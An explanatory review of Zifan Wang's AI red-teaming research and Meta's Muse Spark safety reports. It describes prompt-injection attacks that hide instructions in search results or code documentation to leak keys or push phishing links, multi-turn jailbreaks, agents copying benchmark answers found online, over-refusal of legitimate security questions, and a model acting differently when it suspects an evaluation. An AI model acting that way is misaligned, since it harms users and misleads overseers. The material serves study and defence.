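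The studies that most closely repeat the chat-and-agent comparison use smaller open models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models tools and repeated the harmful requests that each had refused in chat. Between 10% and 52% of those requests then led to an unsafe tool call. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 58% as a chatbot to 3% as an agent.

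Pan's team traced much of the damage to the format in which agents receive descriptions of their tools, a structured notation that resembles computer code. They measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 in chat, 0.740 with the usual tool descriptions, and 0.885 with the same descriptions in plain text. This is hard to reconcile with the dummy-tool check in the 2025 study, where tools alone made little difference. The choice of models may explain the discrepancy, since Kumar's team tested mostly large commercial ones.

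Browser agents did better in a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written injections on browser agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none of 140 attempts worked. But in a coding test, hand-written injections succeeded up to 100% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 79% against GPT-5.4. The threat is different because the user is the victim, but the result fits the guess by Kumar and colleagues that safety training protects the settings it covers and may not carry over to others.

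### A position on red teaming

In June 2025 Wang and four colleagues at Scale AI published *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025), his fullest statement of what the field should be doing. They argue that the many conference papers on red teaming language models, taken together, do not address the right problems. They distinguish the model (the trained network) from the product (an application built on it) and the system (the product together with its monitoring, staff, users and other surroundings). A separate paper, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), similarly complains that testers look for flaws in models and neglect the systems around them.

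Wang and his co-authors want red teamers to test a product against its own safety specification, the rules for what it may and may not do, because harm depends on context. A writing tool for novelists may need to allow erotica, but a maths tutor for children should not. Much of what models refuse to say is also available in public libraries. Testers who use a general list of harms can therefore mark an acceptable answer as a failure. They can also miss real dangers, since a safe model may become dangerous once a developer connects it to a payment service. A specification gives testers a definite goal and a way to tell whether they have reached it. Where none exists, Wang and his co-authors want researchers to work out a plausible one from industry practice or the developer's stated aims.

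They also want threat models that resemble real attacks, repeating a complaint from the field of Wang's doctorate that real attackers don't limit themselves to tiny changes to an image. For chatbots, Wang and colleagues would prioritize whole conversations over single messages, partly because of the human red-teaming study. In their view, threat models for closed models should limit the number of tries, because in practice the company can ban attackers. Threat models for downloaded models should allow retraining, since a few rounds of training are generally enough to break a model's safeguards.

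That last point counts against some of Wang's own work, because the 2023 gibberish strings worked best on open models, which a real attacker could have retrained instead.

An agent may cause harm by combining steps that are safe on their own. For example, it can save a sensitive picture and send email without harm, but emailing that picture to the wrong person is harmful. Testing for this requires realistic websites and virtual machines, which are expensive to build. Researchers who can't afford expert human testers can use language models as attackers. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), on which Wang was last author, is about this approach.

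The paper presents success rates as an unreliable measure of a model's vulnerability. A team that tries one jailbreak, finds that it works and stops will report a 100% success rate. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable.

The argument for judging the whole system is that most misuse takes time, so a company does not have to block every harmful answer immediately unless a single answer could cause a catastrophe. It can review whole conversations, ban users who keep making harmful requests, and patch the weaknesses those users found. Context also determines whether an action is harmful. Saving a password in the browser is fine on a personal computer but risky on a public one, and testing the model alone would not show the difference.

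This argument is convincing for fraud or harassment, where harm builds up over many requests. It is less convincing for the biological and chemical weapons covered by WMDP, where one good answer might be enough to cause serious harm. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases, so even on their account refusals still matter most for the most dangerous requests.

One objection is that companies write their own specifications, so a careless company could pass by promising very little. The paper acknowledges this conflict of interest, since a firm may profit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for some of its users, and it asks testers to look for harms that the specification leaves out. It also accepts that testing against company policy may not capture risks to society as a whole. It recommends that researchers studying those risks choose an explicit standard of harm, perhaps one agreed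 across the industry, but considers this difficult because people disagree about what is harmful.

These are large concessions. A tester can't find a gap in a specification without some outside idea of harm, and the proposal would give that kind of standard lower priority. The browser-agent study also exposed a serious weakness by using a general list of harmful tasks rather than any company's specification, though most developers would presumably forbid nearly everything on the list. The proposal is more useful for testing a particular product than for deciding whether the product should exist.

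Downloadable models are a harder problem for the argument. Nobody monitors a person who runs a copy on their own computer, and there is no account to ban. Wang and colleagues say only that such models are more difficult to red team, because retraining can remove their guardrails, and that open models will probably always exist in some form. Developers can patch some products built on open models, but not private copies, whose only safeguards are inside the model. The human testers had already shown how much knowledge RMU failed to remove. Wang returned to the subject in an October 2025 paper on testing open-weight biology models for biological risk, which is listed in *Research Publications*.

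### Guardrails and benchmarks for agents

The danger of a click can depend on the page, so an agent needs a guardrail that judges each action before it happens. *WebGuard* (2025), by Zheng, Liao and colleagues, with Wang as seventh author, is a dataset for building one. It contains 4,939 actions, each labeled for risk, from 193 websites in 22 fields. Small models trained on these labels judged risk better than larger general-purpose models, but they were still not reliable enough to deploy. A guardrail has to be highly reliable because errors accumulate. If its mistakes were independent, a guardrail that catches 95% of risky actions would catch ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

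Wang's list also includes SWE-bench Pro (2025), which tests whether agents can complete long software-engineering tasks. Its first author, X. Deng, also worked on WebGuard.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), on which Wang was the last of four authors, named a problem with testing agents that can search the web. During a test, the agent may find a page with the question and its answer, which it can then copy. Ordinary contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data.

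The team examined Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, three common tests of knowledge and reasoning. For about 3% of the questions, agents found the test data with correct answers on HuggingFace, a site where researchers share datasets. When the team blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell. Copying answers to 3% of the questions can raise a score by at most three percentage points, but that is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

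Blocking one website only partly solves the problem, because test questions also appear elsewhere. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found stronger signs of the problem in older tests, especially medical ones, whose questions exam-preparation sites and forums often repost. Newer tests had leaked too, mainly through research papers, data-hosting sites and online discussions.

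## Adversarial robustness lead at Meta (2025–2026)

Zifan Wang joined Meta in September 2025, three months after the company bought 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The career profile *Zifan Wang* describes him as a research scientist who focuses on AI safety, red teaming and the robustness of agents at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's most advanced models.

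Muse Spark, the first model in the lab's Muse family, powers Meta's chat assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, lists "Zifan (Sail) Wang" as adversarial robustness lead, a title he also uses in *Research Publications*. The report lists five other core contributors for adversarial robustness. The credits don't separate his work from theirs, so the results can only be attributed to the team he led.

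At least five contributors had written papers with Wang at Scale AI. Jeremy Kritz, one of five people working on robustness, was first author of *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, and he and Julian Michael both co-wrote the red-teaming roadmap. Ziwen Han was first author of the paper on search-time contamination. Sean Hendryx and Summer Yue co-wrote the browser-agent study, and Yue is the contact for the April report. Nathaniel Li, joint first author of the WMDP paper, came from the Center for AI Safety and worked on refusals of chemical and biological requests. Andy Zou, presumably the lead author of the 2023 attack paper, is listed first under "Mitigation Teams", without a title.

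The team drew on its members' earlier work. It used WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge, included the 2023 gibberish strings among its attacks, and based its strongest attacker on *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*.

### What counts as a jailbreak

The main jailbreak test, StrongREJECT v2, has 202 harmful requests in ten areas. The team began with an older public collection and kept 161 requests that scored highly on three measures: how serious the harm would be, how much a wrongdoer would want the answer, and how much a model could add to what is already online. Experienced red teamers then helped write 41 more.

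Each request goes through five stages of increasing strength: the plain request, published attacks, simple single-message attacks, more elaborate single-message attacks, and a conversation in which another language model attacks and adapts when it fails. Testing stops at the first success, so a request reaches the last stage only after about 70 separate messages have failed. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which any stage succeeded.

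This test represents a very persistent attacker with programming access (an API), which the public did not have in April. Meta therefore presents the results as an upper limit on the risk. The test ignores the chance that the attacker would be banned, unlike the threat models Wang's roadmap recommended for closed models.

The team also had to decide which answers counted as harmful. A language model first scores each answer from 0 to 1 (s₁) on whether the jailbreak worked and how helpful the answer is. Team members read answers that had scored at least 0.9 and found that up to 30% were false positives, including some that did not address the question.

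They therefore added a second judge for these high-scoring answers. It checks whether the answer is off the subject, superficial, or little more useful than a public source such as Wikipedia. It also marks the answer against a checklist written for that case, with weights that add up to 1. The total is s₂, and the attack counts as a success only if

s₁ ≥ 0.9 and s₂ ≥ 0.8

Suppose an answer has an s₁ of 0.95, and its checklist has three items with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the answer meets the first two, s₂ is 0.8 and the attack succeeds. If it meets the first and third, s₂ is 0.7 and the attack fails, although the model has supplied most of what the attacker wanted.

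This is stricter than HarmBench, which counts any clear attempt to comply, so success rates from the two tests are not comparable. The team chose the 0.8 threshold after looking at the distribution of scores. The team reports a figure for false alarms but none for harmful answers the judge missed, which would matter just as much to anyone relying on the result.

### The April results

The table gives results for Muse Spark without the product's extra defences. Lower is better in every row. The AgentHarm figures are completion scores for harmful tasks, and the last row shows how often each model refused legitimate questions about computer security.

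| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2, all stages | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Cyber misuse, published attacks | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| AgentHarm | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| AgentDojo, one attempt | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| AgentDojo, five attempts | 33.2% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| False refusals, cyber chat | 11.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |

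The StrongREJECT v2 figure for Muse Spark has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way because it is based on only 202 requests. Its gap with GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, but the gap with Claude is harder to explain that way. Most of the weakness appeared in the last stage. Muse Spark resisted long single messages better than Claude did, but lost that advantage once the attacker could hold a conversation.

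Meta AI was less robust to attacks than its underlying model, with an attack success rate of 52.0% in Thinking mode. The team traced most of the problem to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. These instructions made the model more willing to meet specific requests and sometimes conflicted with the safety rules it had learned in training. The extra defences did not make up for this. A late rewrite of the prompt had already lowered the rate from 63%.

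This is good evidence for the roadmap's view that red teamers should test products as well as models, because a test of the bare model would have missed the problem. However, the test did not cover monitoring users over time, which the roadmap relied on heavily, so it cannot show how much protection such monitoring adds.

The cyber misuse result looks much better for Muse Spark, but the test was easier. It used 600 private requests and only published attacks, without the adaptive attacker. Claude complied with 21.0% of the requests without any attack. Meta thinks such high baseline rates probably reflect looser filtering for business customers, so the ranking may not hold for the versions most people use.

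The defences that kept this rate low also led Meta AI to refuse 17.6% of legitimate cyber questions in Thinking mode and 30.3% in Instant mode, its default. Security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. Meta acknowledged that its defences may be too aggressive.

### Agents and the limits of a baseline

AgentHarm tests agents on openly malicious, multi-step tasks, such as fraud or harassment. Muse Spark scored highest of the four models, though statistically close to Gemini. It did better on agentic cyber misuse, where it complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, compared with 2.7% for GPT-5.4 and 8.5% for Claude.

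Prompt injection was a clearer weakness for Muse Spark. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking, and an attacker tries to divert the agent to a different goal, such as an unauthorised transfer. The team replaced the benchmark's fixed attacks with an adaptive one. Muse Spark was the easiest of the four models to divert, and allowing the attacker five attempts nearly tripled the attack's success rate.

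Meta calls its agent chapter "a forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system". Meta AI had only limited access to outside tools in April, so an attacker could not have used it to carry out most of these tasks. This limited access is a fair reason not to treat the AgentDojo figure as a measure of current danger.

That defence is weaker for web search, which Meta AI already had. In Search-PI, another of the team's tests, attackers hide instructions in search results to make the model pass on phishing links, leak personal details or give wrong answers. On the simpler set, Muse Spark followed the hidden instructions 22.2% of the time on one attempt, compared with 27.1% for Gemini, 5.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.5% for Claude. On a harder set of 30 tasks, Muse Spark's rate was 77.3%, the highest of the four models.

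Meta replies that Meta AI is good at keeping forbidden material in search results out of its answers. But the check behind that claim used material such as instructions for crimes. A filter for criminal content might not catch a false link in an otherwise correct answer.

### Muse Spark 1.1

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July 2026. Outside developers could now connect the model to their own tools through an API, so the agent attacks that had been hypothetical in April became possible in ordinary use.

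The July report credits two teams rather than individual authors and lists Nathaniel Li as the contact, so its results can't be attributed to Wang. Meta was also hiring other security specialists. *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, co-founders of the security company Virtue AI, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with members of their team. Two weeks was probably too short for them to have changed the model much.

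The table gives the main robustness results for both versions of Muse Spark and three rivals. The FORTRESS scores are average risk scores instead of success rates, and lower is again better.

| Test | Version 1.1 | Version 1.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2 | 0.5% | 25.2% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 51.0% |
| AgentDojo, one attempt | 0.7% | 11.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
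| SWE-PI Agent, one attempt | 24.2% | – | 51.5% | 1.5% | 91.9% |
| SWE-PI Agent, five attempts | 68.2% | – | 97.7% | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| FORTRESS (run by Scale AI) | 12.3 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 29.8 |
| ART, 100 attempts (run by Gray Swan) | 23.8% | 66.6% | 30.8% | 9.6% | 45.5% |

On StrongREJECT v2, 0.5% is one request out of 202. The rate for Muse Spark 1.0 is 25.2% here (51 successes against it) but was 44.6% (90 successes) in April on the same requests. Meta explains in a footnote that it had kept revising the judge to reduce false positives, which lowered the rates for both Muse Spark 1.0 and Gemini. If the new judge is right and accounts for the whole change, more than two in five of the April successes were false positives, even after the second check.

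The fall from 25.2% to 0.5% is a better measure of progress because the same judge produced both figures. But the April figures are no longer a reliable measure of how often Muse Spark gave harmful answers. The new figures also call for caution, because the correction was large and a judge can also become too lenient.

False refusals on ordinary borderline questions fell from 8.0% to 4.8%, so the model did not become safer simply by refusing more often. On a cleaned-up version of AgentHarm, it scored 3.4% on harmful tasks and refused 16.5% of harmless ones, compared with 0% and 37.5% for Claude.

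Muse Spark 1.1 resisted attacks less well on SWE-PI Agent, a new test for coding agents, than on AgentDojo, where the results suggested that the problem was almost solved. In SWE-PI Agent, the attacker hides instructions in a software project's documentation to make the agent hand over a secret key. With five attempts, the attacker succeeded 68.2% of the time. Meta ran this test without the safeguards that a developer should add, such as limits on which tools an agent can use, and concluded that the model's own resistance is not enough.

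### Company tests and outside tests

A company that tests its own model chooses the requests, the attacks and the judge. Meta's content policy also defines what counts as a violation in StrongREJECT v2. This follows the roadmap's advice to test a product against its own specification, but it gives Muse Spark an advantage over rivals trained on other policies, at least where the policies differ. Some rivals had an advantage too, because their APIs had built-in safety checks that the team could not turn off. The team was therefore sometimes comparing a model without such checks to one with them.

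Before the April launch, Meta also commissioned outside tests from HandshakeAI, whose human red teamers spent about 149 hours on Muse Spark and Meta AI. They made 58 attempts against Meta AI's Thinking mode, each a series of reworded prompts. In nine of these, they obtained material that Meta agreed the assistant should have refused. After repairs, they retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and two still succeeded.

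Nine out of 58 is about 16%, far below the 52.0% from Meta's automated attacks. In the 2024 study that Wang co-wrote at Scale AI, people had done much better than automated attacks. The requests were different, so the comparison is rough, but automated attackers had evidently improved. Meta's conversational attacker also used strategies from experienced human testers.

The Scale AI and Gray Swan results support the claim that version 1.1 is more robust, but suggest that StrongREJECT v2 overstates the improvement. The FORTRESS risk score fell by about two fifths, while the success rate on Meta's own test fell almost to zero. The two scales differ, but Meta had trained version 1.1 against jailbreaks, and this training may have helped most against attacks like Meta's own. Gray Swan's attackers still reached nearly a quarter of their targets when given 100 attempts.

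These testers were not entirely independent. Meta owns almost half of Scale AI, and Julian Michael co-wrote the FORTRESS paper before contributing to Meta's April report. Andy Zou is the first author of the paper behind Gray Swan's test. These ties don't show that the results are wrong. In April, Gray Swan found Muse Spark the most vulnerable of four models, and Meta published the result.

Outside testing does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, found that the original Muse Spark showed more awareness of being evaluated than any other model it had tested. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or was decisive for the launch. In July, about 10% of the reasoning records from AgentHarm still contained suspicions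 that the scenario was a safety test or the request was not genuine. Meta plans to use more complex tests of agent misuse.
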